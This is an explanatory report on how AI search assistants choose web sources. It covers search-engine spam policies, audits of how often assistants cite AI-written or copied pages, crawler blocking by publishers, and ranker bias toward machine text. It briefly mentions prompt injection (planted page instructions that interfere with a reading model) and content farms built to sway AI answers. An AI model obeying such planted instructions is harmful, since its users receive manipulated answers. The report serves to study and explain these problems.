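An agent that needs only one good source loses little by reading a faithful copy, and it benefits if the original is paywalled or hard to follow. Copying is also normal in the news business. Metales and colleagues matched 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 to a near-copy at another outlet. In a sample they labelled, most of the real copies were agency stories, articles shared between newspapers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces.

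AI editing can also bring new information online. Dolezal and colleagues point out that it can help people who write in a second language or find writing difficult to take part. Suppose a nurse in Porto knows a lot about treating leg ulcers but writes awkward English, and has a model correct an article they wrote on the subject. The corrected article is still an independent source, because it contains first-hand knowledge that no other page has.

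## What do search engines and AI companies do to keep these pages out?

Google and Bing push mass-produced pages of little value down the rankings or drop them from the index, but neither bans AI writing as such. This also keeps those pages from any AI assistant that relies on the same index. Two independent audits suggest that Google's updates help only temporarily or make little difference, though both audits began before Google adopted its current rules in 2024. Meanwhile, many reputable publishers refuse AI companies' crawlers, which leaves agents with fewer good pages.

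### Google's rules

Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced three new spam policies. The broadest covers scaled content abuse, which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users. Examples in Google's current rules include using AI to produce many pages that add nothing for users, running scraped text through synonym-swapping or translation software, and spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are. A separate policy on scraping covers republished pages that add nothing to the original, whether the copier changed a few words or none. Google can also demote a whole site after many valid copyright complaints, so a newspaper like the Calderwick Courier has some recourse against its copiers.

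Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed web address and filling it with low-value pages that benefit from its old reputation. The tattoo posts at the former address of the Center for Governmental Studies look like a clear case. Site reputation abuse is similar, except that the original site is still running. A medical site might host another company's page about the best casinos, and that page would then rank higher than it would elsewhere.

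None of these policies neatly fits a company like Brown Brothers Media, which bought titles that were still publishing. Their domains hadn't expired, and the new articles belonged to the sites' owner, not to a third party. Google would probably have to rely on the rule against scaled content abuse.

Automated systems find many of the violations, and Google's staff review some sites. A reviewer can impose a penalty called a manual action, which the site owner can ask Google to reconsider.

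Google has had to weaken the site reputation rule in Europe. Publishers complained, and the EU found that Google was demoting news sites that carried content from commercial partners, according to Citizen Digital's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* reports that since 30 August 2026, manual actions under this rule have not affected results shown to users in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. Google may instead treat the offending section as a separate site in those countries and rank it on its own merits. This could still remove much of the benefit of a borrowed reputation, but Google says the separation isn't automatic and its systems take time to learn. ITIF's *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) presents the change as a cost of the EU's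 Digital Markets Act.

### Why Google doesn't ban AI writing

Sullivan and Nelson (2023), writing for Google's search quality team, said that appropriate use of AI was within the guidelines. Google's earlier policy on "automatically-generated content" also treated automation as spam only when the main purpose was to manipulate rankings. Google broadened the policy in 2024 because it isn't always clear whether software alone produced a poor page.

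A ban on AI writing would depend on imperfect detectors and penalise useful sites along with poor ones. It would also miss content farms that pay people to write low-quality articles, as Demand Media often did.

But a page doesn't show its owner's purpose, so Google has to infer it from signs such as duplicated text or a large number of pages. Value is also a matter of judgement. Google refers site owners to the guidelines for its human quality raters, which cover pages made with little effort, originality or added value. The machine-written guide to swimming in Calderwick contains no original reporting, but some readers may find it useful to have the details in one place. The scaled content rule also covers only people who make many pages. Even if Google enforced all its rules perfectly, its results would still contain a lot of AI writing.

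### The spam updates of 2025 and 2026

Google uses the term "spam update" for a notable improvement to its automated spam systems. It lists one for 2025, which began in August and took almost 27 days to roll out, and four for 2026. The March, June and August 2026 updates each took less than three days, and the fourth ran from 24 September to 8 October.

Google says little about what these updates achieve. It published the share of queries that Panda affected in 2011 but declined to give that figure for the March 2026 update, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google March 2026 Spam Update Unleashed (& Finished)* (2026). When the September update finished, Google didn't say which policies the update had targeted.

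Outsiders therefore try to measure the effects with rank trackers, programs that run the same searches every day and record which pages appear. Search Engine Journal's *Google Confirms August Spam Update Is Complete* (2025) reported that early data on the August 2025 update showed only muted effects. The August 2026 update seems to have done more. The tracking company SE Ranking followed 100,000 US search terms and found that 16.71% of the pages in the top ten fell below position 100, compared with 9.2% over a similar period in July. Fernandez (2026), in *The August 2026 spam update hit rankings 82% harder*, notes that SE Ranking didn't analyse which pages or sites had fallen, so the figures don't show whether those pages were spam.

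GSQi (2026), a search consultancy, describes sites that lost rankings in August and were full of mass-produced or AI-generated text. It selected sites that had already lost rankings, so its cases don't show how many similar sites kept theirs. Search Engine Journal cites anecdotal reports that the update caught AI content, and a Google research paper on a system for shutting down whole networks of AI spam. Such a system could work against networks like the French news sites, but the paper's existence doesn't show that Google uses the system in search.

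The most careful test, though small, was of the September update. In *Google closes the November Core Update and announces the December one*, Peña de Luna (2026) tracked 608 search terms on Google Spain for 18 projects, nearly all for clients of an agency, and published the method before seeing the results. During the rollout, the sites lost an average of 6.8% of their top-ten places each day, compared with 1.8% normally. But most of the losses were brief. Three weeks after the start, 14 of 391 top-ten places were still lost (3.6%), compared with 11 of 377 (2.9%) in an earlier period of the same length. Chance alone would produce at least 14 losses about a quarter of the time.

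These clients were ordinary businesses such as car companies and law firms. The result suggests that the update did them little lasting harm, but it provides almost no evidence about content farms. If Google had removed many spam pages that ranked above these businesses, more of their pages should have moved up. Only six pages entered the top ten and stayed, compared with 13 in the earlier period, though these numbers are too small to prove much.

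The trackers may also have been wrong about some of the turmoil in September. Google's rules forbid automated searches, including those used to check rankings. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that Google has shown altered results to suspected trackers since September, often replacing the tracked sites with forums and social media. Estimates of the affected share range from 5% to 20% of result pages, depending on the tracking company. In November, Peña de Luna's tracker placed one client at positions 40, 5, 34 and 41 on successive days for a major search term. In Google's own records, the client stayed between first and second place throughout, and about 70 people a day clicked on the result.

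### Bing's rules

Bing's written policy on machine-generated content used to be much stricter. In its old guidelines, Bing called such content "malicious" and said it would lead to penalties, according to Search Engine Journal. In February 2026, Microsoft replaced this with a warning that Bing may leave out large-scale content produced "without oversight, quality control, or editorial review".

Bing's new wording is about how a page was produced, while Google's rules emphasise why it was produced and whether it helps anyone. A search engine can't easily check either. A page doesn't show whether an editor read it, and the owner can credit an invented editor.

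The old wording probably made less difference than it suggests. Research by He and Govindan had already found many machine-written sites among Bing's top results in 2025, before the change. The new rule may be closer to what Bing was already doing.

The guidelines now also cover Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. They prohibit text designed to trigger citations in AI answers, as well as prompt injection, which means placing instructions on a page to interfere with a model that reads it.

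According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing*, Microsoft also says that AI systems group similar pages and choose one to represent the group, and that page may be outdated. The advice is for owners who have several similar pages on their own sites. If AI systems also group pages across different sites, five copies wouldn't look like five sources, but the page chosen could be a copy instead of the Courier's original.

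### Have search results improved?

The best-known audit predates Google's 2024 rules. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) searched for the best products in 7,392 categories. About every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, they collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. Google made 11 substantial ranking updates during the study.

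Most of the results contained affiliate links, although only a small share of product reviews on the web do. Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average and more repetitive text. The researchers also ran the searches on ChatNoir, an academic search engine that uses the keyword formula BM25, and it returned far fewer affiliate pages and less spam. This doesn't show that BM25 is a better defence, because website owners have little reason to optimise pages for an academic search engine and ChatNoir searched a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages.

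Ranking updates, especially Google's, reduced the spam for a while, but it came back. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that search engines seemed to be losing to the spammers. Their evidence covers only product reviews, where a high ranking is unusually profitable. Affiliate links are also common on honest review sites, and even the researchers sometimes disagreed about whether a site was a magazine or a content farm.

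*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), a broader audit, also found little improvement. It compared results from October 2023 and March 2024. On average, only 35.7% of the pages first returned for a query were still there in March. Google completed three core updates (broad changes to ranking) and two spam updates during the study, but they had no large effect on the average quality of the sites. Quality could still have improved for particular kinds of query.

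Google also showed a warning banner when the results for a query seemed poor, but has since discontinued it. In the first round, 301 queries had the banner. By the second, 154 of them had lost it and 74 others had gained it.

Neither audit measured the share of results written by AI. To test the current rules properly, researchers would need to collect the results for a fixed set of queries before and after an update, then check whether the pages were written by AI and whether they are accurate. Google's restrictions on automated searches make that harder for researchers outside the company.

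### How do AI assistants choose sources?

Google applies the same spam rules to its AI answers as to its ordinary results. It clarified this on 15 May 2026 without adding new rules, according to PPC Land (2026). In November 2026, Google also published ranking principles. According to Peña de Luna's summary, Google uses the same criteria for every type of result, including AI Overviews (the AI summaries above its search results), and doesn't design its systems to favour any site.

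In practice, Google's AI products choose very different sources from its ordinary search. Grossman, Liu and colleagues, in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 queries through Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. On average, only 18% of the sources returned by either Google Search or AI Overviews appeared in both. The AI products also relied less on popular sites:

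| | Google Search | AI Overviews | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top source is one of the 1,000 most popular sites | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Sources about politicians that come from sites with medium or low credibility ratings | 10.6% | 11.4% | 15.0% |

Popularity is only a rough guide to quality. The best source on the Mill Lane pool, for example, is a small council's website. The AI products were also less likely to cite government and educational sites, but no more likely to cite sites flagged as security threats. The differences in credibility are small, and only about half of the sources have ratings. Content farms are probably more common in the unrated half, because raters tend to cover established outlets.

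Google may also protect its AI Overviews by showing them less often for trending queries. They appeared for only 8.1% of trending queries, compared with 51.5% of typical ones, which Grossman and colleagues suggest could be a safeguard. Even so, hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview stated that Paul had won. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account supported this.

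Microsoft gives site owners more detailed advice about getting into AI answers. It recommends stating facts directly, keeping each page to one subject and putting the essential information near the top. The advice doesn't address where a page's information came from. Clear pages probably help Copilot, but a content farm can easily have a model follow this format.

A Google penalty doesn't automatically keep a page out of other companies' assistants. A content farm that Google has removed from its search results could still appear in the indexes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity build, unless those companies also filter it out.

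Some operations now write mainly for AI assistants. Older search spam had to attract human readers, but *GEOHunter* (2026) points out that AI search lets such pages have influence even if nobody reads them.

### When reputable publishers block AI crawlers

Publishers' choices also affect what an agent can read. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. They checked each site's robots.txt file for rules against 63 AI-related programs. They also visited the sites posing as Anthropic's crawlers to see which would refuse to serve a page.

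| | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt bars at least one AI program | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| robots.txt bars Common Crawl's crawler | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| robots.txt bars ChatGPT-User | 45.3% | Below 5% |
| Site refuses a visitor calling itself ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |

Reputable sites have long been more likely than misinformation sites to block AI crawlers in their robots.txt files, and the gap has grown quickly. In September 2023, 23% of reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 4.6% of misinformation sites. By May 2025, the figures were nearly 60% and 9.2%. Publishers also react to news about particular companies. In July 2024, a month after reports that Perplexity's crawler was ignoring robots.txt, 26 reputable sites that had given it partial access barred it completely.

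Suppose that 80 of 100 pages about a subject are on reputable sites and 20 are on misinformation sites. If Common Crawl's crawler obeys rules as common as those in the table, it can collect about 41 of the reputable pages and 19 of the others. The misinformation share rises from 20% to 32%, although nobody has published a new false page. In general:

new share = u × (1 − m) / [u × (1 − m) + (1 − u) × (1 − r)]

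Here u is the share of all the pages that are unreliable, m is the share of misinformation sites that block the crawler, and r is the share of reputable sites that block it.

The two kinds of site refused the supposed ClaudeBot outright about equally often, perhaps because many misinformation sites use security software that rejects unfamiliar programs, whatever the owner thinks of AI. Refusals alone would therefore leave the misinformation share at about 20%, so the selection effect depends mostly on whether crawlers obey robots.txt, which the study didn't test. Because ChatGPT-User may not follow these rules, the effect is probably smaller on pages that ChatGPT opens for a user than on training data.

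The study also gives no blocking rate for content farms, which are different from misinformation sites. Content farms that sell influence over AI answers have a strong incentive to let agents access their pages.

The effect on live answers is clearest in Gemini. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers that both Google Search and AI Overviews used for at least 20 queries each but Gemini never cited. They included the New York Times, the BBC, Reuters and Nature. All 21 block Google-Extended, and blocking it keeps a site's pages out of Gemini's cited sources as well as its training. Google evidently respects the block, so the publishers' own settings kept them out of Gemini's answers.

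Google says that blocking Google-Extended doesn't affect AI Overviews, but AI Overviews were also less likely to cite sites that blocked it, even after the researchers accounted for popularity and subject. The reason is unclear. These sites may also be more likely to have paywalls or limit the text that Google can show, and the comparison didn't adjust for either.

Microsoft's controls can have a similar effect. A site can use one tag to keep a page out of Copilot's answers, or another to limit Copilot to the page's address, title and snippet.

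Paywalls can make a page visible in search but unreadable to an agent. Google lets a publisher show its crawler the full article while asking human visitors to pay. The Courier's report on the pool could therefore rank first in Google, while an agent without a subscription gets only the opening lines.

Grossman and colleagues call for AI companies to share revenue with publishers, which would give publishers a reason to let agents read their work.

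## How often do AI assistants cite AI-written pages?

In most audits, between 7% and 46% of the pages that AI assistants cited were classified as AI-written. The highest figures come from requests for the best product or service, and the lower ones mostly from questions about health, politics and the environment. Researchers also used different detectors and cut-offs, which can change the result more than the choice of assistant. No audit has counted content farms, and evidence on copied articles comes mainly from one 2025 test.

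### Four assistants and 712 questions

The widest comparison of assistants is *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), which put 712 English questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions on health and politics came from people who had used AI search tools in spring 2025, and those on the environment came from users of a climate chatbot in 2023. A program typed each question into the assistants' ordinary websites, with ChatGPT's web search turned on, and collected the citations.

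The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers extracted text from 19,154 of them (73%); the rest included PDFs, videos and deleted pages. Pangram's detector classified 16% of the readable pages as AI-generated. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged pages for a disclosure of AI use and found none.

| Assistant | Pages cited per question | AI-written share | AI-written pages per question |
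|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 8.4 | 27.8% | 2.3 |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 14.7% | 1.1 |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 9.4% | 0.7 |
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 7.3% | 1.1 |

AI-written pages are half as large a share of ChatGPT's citations as of Gemini's, but ChatGPT cites twice as many pages, so users of either see about one AI-written page per question. ChatGPT's 7.3% is a share of all the pages it cited, including those with no readable text. If 73% of its pages were readable, as in the whole sample, about 10% of the readable ones would be AI-written, compared with 16% overall. The other three percentages differ by up to one point from those calculated from the paper's own counts.

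Copilot's high share may be related to Bing, where He and Govindan found that machine-made sites ranked almost as high as others. The audit didn't test this explanation.

AI-written pages came mostly from sites that the assistants rarely cited. The 25 most-cited sites, led by Wikipedia, supplied 23.8% of all citations but only 2.9% of the AI-written pages. Blocking the 35 sites with the most AI-written pages would exclude only a quarter of those pages.

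The true share is probably above 16%. To estimate how much AI writing Pangram misses, the researchers ran it on 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI slop. Pangram classified 33 as human-written, and GPTZero classified 32 that way. If all 105 were machine-written, Pangram caught about 69% of them, and correcting for the misses would raise the share from 16% to 23%. But the journalists had identified sites, not individual articles, so people may have written some of the 33.

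### Google's AI Overviews

Assistants might cite AI-written pages simply because those pages rank well in search. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests this by comparing the pages that AI Overviews cited with Google's ordinary results for the same queries. AI Overviews cited AI-written pages more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers accounted for rank.

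One of the four authors, Jonathan Gillham, founded Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector. The company has a commercial interest in showing that AI text is a problem, though the share it reports is modest. htxt's *AI content is starting to flood the top Google search results* (2024) covers the company's earlier findings and quotes Gillham.

That share appears in Lambert's *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated*, a company article that seems to describe the same data. It covers 29,000 real queries about health, finance, law and politics. Originality.ai's detector classed 10.4% of the citations as AI-generated and 74.4% as human-written, and couldn't classify the other 15.2%. Excluding the unclassified citations raises the AI share to 12.3%.

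Of the citations, 52% were to pages outside Google's top 100 results for the query. AI-written pages made up 12.8% of these, compared with 7.7% of the citations inside the top 100. Kakimov and colleagues likewise attribute most of the difference they found to citations of pages outside the results. These pages have no rank for the user's query, so adjusting for rank can't fully explain how Google found them.

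One possible explanation is query fan-out, in which the system runs several related searches for one query. Ahrefs, a company that sells search data, has suggested that AI Overviews cite the pages that come up most often across these searches, according to Search Engine Journal. A page could then rank first for a related search without appearing in the results for the user's own words. The extra searches may reach parts of the web with more AI writing, in which case the finding wouldn't show that Google's model favors AI prose. In Ahrefs' data, 18.2% of the unranked pages were YouTube pages, so they weren't all obscure articles.

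Rank matters a great deal for the roughly half of AI Overview citations that come from the top ten search results. Lambert's *52% of AI Overview Citations Appear in the Top-10 Google Search Results* reports that, in the Originality.ai data, the top-ranked page has a 58% chance of being cited, compared with an average of 38% for the top ten. Keeping AI-written pages out of the top results should therefore keep many of them out of the Overview too.

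### Two audits of ChatGPT by the same agency

Graphite, the agency that estimated that AI writes half of new articles, has audited ChatGPT's citations twice. In the first audit, it found that 18% of the citations were to AI-written pages, and in the second, more than double that share.

For the first, *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, Graphite wrote 1,000 questions, spread evenly over ten subjects such as food, news and technology. It kept only the English articles and list-style articles among the citations, and counted an article as AI-generated if Surfer's detector attributed more than half of its text to AI. AI-generated articles made up 18% of those cited by ChatGPT, 18% of those cited by Perplexity, and 14% of those in Google's first two pages of results in June 2025. Graphite estimates that Surfer wrongly flags 4.2% of human-written text and misses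 0.6% of AI text. Correcting for this would lower the 18% to about 14.5%.

The second audit appears in *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026), a paper mainly about simulations in which models retrieve pages written from their own answers. Druck and Smith, who also worked on the first audit, collected the pages ChatGPT cited for about 1,000 questions and counted a page as AI-generated if GPTZero labelled it "AI" or "Mixed". The AI-generated share was 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

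Most of the gap between the two audits probably comes from the types of question asked. In the second, 843 of the 1,002 questions asked ChatGPT to compare things such as products, businesses or restaurants. For these, the AI share rose from 41.1% in January to 45.8% in June. The other 159 asked for general advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding, and the AI share for these rose from 20.6% to 27.5%. The January figure for general advice is close to the first audit's 18%. If each type of question had produced half the cited pages, the overall June figure would have been about 37%.

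The comparison questions also aren't a random sample of what people ask. Some came from a Graphite tool for tracking prompts, and Druck and Smith note that marketers target questions like these. Companies have the most to gain from publishing pages that answer them.

Counting "Mixed" pages also raises the second audit's figures, because a mostly human-written article with some AI paragraphs can get that label. The rise between January and June is more reliable than either month's figure because the questions and the counting rule stayed the same, but the audit can't show whether the rise came from changes in the web or in ChatGPT.

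For comparison questions, at least, figures from Graphite's own researchers no longer support its claim that AI-generated articles largely don't appear in Google and ChatGPT. Graphite was still making that claim in May 2026.

### How much AI text makes a page AI-written?

An audit by Ahrefs shows how far the cut-off alone can move the result. Ong (2025), in *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing*, took the top three citations from a million AI Overviews and ran the company's own detector on about 500,000 of the pages. Adding up the published categories gives the share that would count as AI-written under different rules:

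| Minimum share of the page's text classed as AI | Share of cited pages |
|---|---|
| Any AI text | 91.4% |
| 11% | 80.2% |
| 41% | 36.2% |
| 71% | 11.5% |
| All of it | 3.6% |

The top rows are hard to believe. The same Ahrefs detector found some AI text on 74% of new pages, while Dolezal and colleagues, using Pangram, estimated that about 35% of new pages involved AI in the same year. Ahrefs' detector probably mislabels a lot of human writing as AI when it is used to detect small amounts of AI text.

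Estimates for the same assistant can also vary by detector. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) found that Originality.ai's detector classed 22.6% of the health pages ChatGPT cited as AI-derived, though it could classify only 305 pages, about half the sample. In the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, Pangram flagged 200 of the 3,121 pages that ChatGPT cited for health questions, or roughly 9% after allowing for unreadable pages. The two studies also used different questions, so the detectors may not account for the whole gap.

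### Is this more than chance would give?

If an assistant picked pages at random, its citations would contain the same share of AI writing as the pages it picked from. Comparing the two shares is fair only if they were measured on similar pages with similar detectors, and few of the available figures are well matched in this way.

| Audit | AI share of cited pages | Closest figure for the web |
|---|---|---|
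| Graphite, 2025 | 18% of articles | About 50% of new articles, same detector |
| Ong, 2025 | 91.4%, counting any AI text | 74% of new pages, same detector |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026 | 16% | 10% to 32.8% of existing English pages |
| Druck and Smith, June 2026 | 42.7% | 49.9% of new articles, average of three detectors |

The first row could mean that assistants avoid AI-written articles, but it could also result from their citing many old pages, which people almost always wrote. In the *Authority Signals* sample, only 36.4% of ChatGPT's health sources were dated 2024 or later. If the articles in Graphite's audit were of similar age, and AI wrote half of the recent ones and none of the others, an article chosen at random would have about an 18% chance of being AI-written, which matches the share Graphite found.

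Ong's figures suggest the opposite, but the same company found some AI text on 86.5% of top-ranking pages. So most of the difference between 74% and 91.4% was already present in ordinary search results.

Whether the 16% reported by Allaham and Diakopoulos is high or low compared with the web as a whole depends on which survey of the web is right. It is above Pew Research Center's 10% but about half of the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages. It is close to the 16% to 21% predicted by weighting sites by their links, which is roughly what one would expect if assistants used a search engine that favours well-linked sites and had no further preference for or against AI writing.

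Questions about the best product are harder to judge. The 45.8% in June is well above the share for existing English pages, but pages that answer such questions tend to be recent and commercial, and both kinds of page are more often AI-written. To find out what share to expect by chance, researchers would have to collect several hundred pages that could answer each question and run the same detector on all of them. Kakimov and colleagues come closest to this. They compared citations with search results for the same query and found more AI-written pages among the citations, but they covered only sensitive subjects on Google.

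All these audits count only the pages an assistant cited, but pages it read without citing may matter too. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, planted pages lowered accuracy although the model hardly ever cited them. However, Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, reports that most of ChatGPT's free answers to logged-out users involved no web search. Druck and Smith dropped questions that didn't trigger a search, and Allaham and Diakopoulos switched search on, so a typical free user will see fewer AI-written sources than either audit implies.

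The type of question also affects how often Google shows an AI Overview. In tests by Grossman and colleagues, Google showed one for 94.6% of complex questions taken from Reddit but only 17.4% of short shopping searches.

The figures may already be out of date. Southern also reports that by October 2026, government health, research and regulators' sites had risen among ChatGPT's most-cited US sites, while sites that publish explainers had fallen. This could mean that ChatGPT now cites less AI writing, but the ranking leaves out rarely cited sites, which were the source of most AI-written pages in the earlier audit.

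### Company pages and content farms

A gym's own price page is a good source even if a detector flags it as AI-written. A content farm's list of the best gyms in Calderwick may get the same flag, but nobody involved has visited any of the gyms. If the gym publishes such a list and ranks itself first, the page comes from a real business with a reason to mislead.

None of the audits separates these cases. In Allaham and Diakopoulos' audit, the sites with the most AI-written pages included Reddit, the Times of India and small specialist sites about health or the environment. One was factually.co, a self-described "AI-powered research tool", which supplied 28 pages. Many of the flagged pages on government sites came from PubMed Central, an archive of scientific papers, so they probably reflect researchers' use of AI more than the government's.

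Counting the AI-written pages cited from each site doesn't help much in telling content farms from ordinary sites. Two thirds of the sites with any such pages among the citations had only one, which could be the only article on a plumber's site or one of 10,000 on a content farm.

Northwestern University's Medill Spiegel Research Center classified 1,024 sources from 69 AI Overviews by owner, and found that affiliate publishers and companies' own pages did well when people were looking for information. Running an AI-text detector on such a sample and checking who owned the flagged sites would show how many of the AI-written pages came from content farms.

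Researchers can count citations of AI-written pages without a detector when a whole site is known to be AI-written. The clearest example is Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* reports that Ahrefs counted more than 263,000 appearances of Grokipedia in ChatGPT. According to Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, Wikipedia has five times as many pages as Grokipedia and 70 times as many citations, so assistants cite it about 14 times as often per page. But Wikipedia also gets 1,615 times as much traffic, so Grokipedia gets about 23 times as many citations per human visitor.

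ChatGPT is more likely than AI Overviews to cite Grokipedia. Ahrefs says this is because AI Overviews rely heavily on search results, where Grokipedia ranks much lower than Wikipedia.

### Copied articles among the citations

These audits would usually count a word-for-word copy of a reporter's article as human-written. The best evidence on copies is *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism that Columbia Journalism Review published in March 2025.

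The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers. They gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address, for 1,600 queries in all. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in the top three results, so a tool that cited a copy had missed an original that was easy to find.

Several tools cited copies anyway. Perplexity had a partnership with the Texas Tribune, but Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions of the newspaper's articles for three of the ten excerpts, and the free version cited an unofficial copy for one. ChatGPT cited Yahoo News's republished copy of a USA Today article, although USA Today blocks ChatGPT's crawler.

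A licensed copy on Yahoo News is a reliable place to read the article, even if the original publisher loses the visit. An unauthorised copy may contain changes, and it may not be updated when the original changes. The Tow Center reported examples of both but gave no total for either, so its test shows that assistants cite copies, but not how often.

The tools made other mistakes more often. DeepSeek named the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts, and 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages. The test used early 2025 versions and asked each one about each excerpt only once. Few people use an assistant to trace a passage they already have. In ordinary use, an assistant looks for an answer rather than a particular article, and a copy that contains the answer is often enough. Copies could therefore be more common in everyday answers than in this test.

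### Deep-research agents

Deep-research agents search for minutes and write long reports that cite many pages. At the 16% rate in Allaham and Diakopoulos' audit, an agent that cited 50 pages would cite about eight AI-written ones. The rate could well be higher for these agents, because long searches reach lower-ranked results. In Graphite's first audit, AI-written articles were more common below tenth place in Google than above it, and made up 7% of the articles in first place.

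Nobody seems to have measured how often AI assistants cite AI-written pages. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that traces a claim from the report to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source. Existing audits mostly check whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that 40% to 68% of citations in AI search engines were accurate.

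*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested reports from 14 models and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but the cited facts were less reliable. Factual accuracy fell as the models searched more.

*Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) comes closest to checking where the information originated. It reports a small test of Google's and OpenAI's tools on surveys of scientific literature, in which both relied mostly on survey papers and summaries instead of the original research. Those sources may all be human-written and accurate, but several of them may describe the same experiment.

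## Why do retrieval systems pick machine-written pages?

Retrieval systems mostly pick machine-written pages because those pages match the question closely, or because hardly any other page answers it. Some rankers also give machine wording slightly higher scores than human wording with the same meaning, an effect known as source bias. Researchers have found this bias in many of the rankers they tested, but it looks too small to explain the results of larger experiments. Search companies publish little about their rankers, so outsiders can't tell how strong the bias is in the systems that agents use.

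### Same meaning, different score

Sunhao Dai and colleagues had the model Llama 2 rewrite every passage in two test collections without changing the meaning, then mixed the rewrites with the human originals. Embedding-based rankers tended to put the rewrites higher. Dai's team named this tendency "source bias" in 2024.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the test with three of the same rankers and got the same result. But all three had already been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions with passages that people marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl suspected that this training caused the result, so they also tested rankers that hadn't yet had it. The table shows how often the first result was a relevant passage of each kind.

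| Ranker | SciFact, human text first | SciFact, AI text first | NQ320K, human text first | NQ320K, AI text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, before MS MARCO | 27.7% | 22.7% | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| Contriever, after MS MARCO | 24.0% | 31.0% | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| E5, before MS MARCO | 5.3% | 20.3% | 33.2% | 19.7% |
| E5, after MS MARCO and other data | 26.0% | 32.7% | 26.1% | 35.1% |

Before the training, Contriever favoured human text on both collections, while E5 favoured human text on one and AI text on the other. Afterwards, both models favoured AI text on both collections. The training also made them better at finding relevant passages, whether written by humans or AI, so a search company that skipped it to avoid the bias would have a less accurate retriever.

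*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider test of 13 rankers on 14 collections. Each of the top five results is weighted by its place, with place i counting 1/log₂(1 + i), so first place counts 1, second 0.63 and fifth 0.39. The score is the human share of the total weight minus the AI share, and runs from −1 (all AI) to 1 (all human). If AI passages hold first and third place and human passages hold the other three, the score is −0.02, or almost even.

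The five rankers trained mainly on labelled relevance data, such as MS MARCO, favoured AI text in all 70 combinations of ranker and collection, and 61 of those results were statistically significant. Their average score was about −0.10, meaning AI passages took 55% of the weighted places and human passages 45%. Five general-purpose embedding models showed no consistent preference. They favoured AI text in only 29 of 70 combinations, with one model favouring it on 13 of the 14 collections and another on only two.

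Huang and colleagues then trained three other rankers on MS MARCO. The rankers favoured AI text in 16 of 42 combinations before the training and in 38 afterwards. The training sometimes weakened an already strong preference for AI text, as it did for E5 on SciFact.

Both teams used collections that pair every human passage with a machine-written version. Real web pages rarely come in such pairs, and large search engines also use links and site-wide signals, which could easily outweigh a 55 to 45 split. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that keyword rankers, by contrast, don't consistently favour AI text.

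### What rankers learn from relevant passages

An early explanation was that embedding-based rankers give high scores to machine-written text because their architectures are similar to those of the language models that produce it. Another was perplexity, the measure of predictability that Binoculars and similar detectors use. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argues that rankers learned to reward predictable writing from human text alone, long before ChatGPT. This had little effect while people wrote nearly every page, and began to push human pages down only when large amounts of very predictable machine text arrived. On this account, source bias is inherent in any ranker built on a pretrained language model.

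Xion and Nejdl's results are evidence against an inherent preference for machine-written text in these rankers, since some favoured human text until they were trained on MS MARCO. Xion and Nejdl also measured perplexity with the rankers' own networks and found that it agreed with relevance about as often as expected by chance.

Huang and colleagues attribute this preference to the training data. For each query, training adjusts the vectors from the ranker's neural network until a passage that someone marked as relevant scores higher than the other passages. If the relevant passages also tend to be more fluent, the network can reduce its errors by scoring fluent writing slightly higher, whatever the query. Huang and colleagues found such a difference in the MS MARCO dataset, where relevant passages were more predictable than the rest and used slightly rarer words. AI passages differ from human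 ones in the same two ways.

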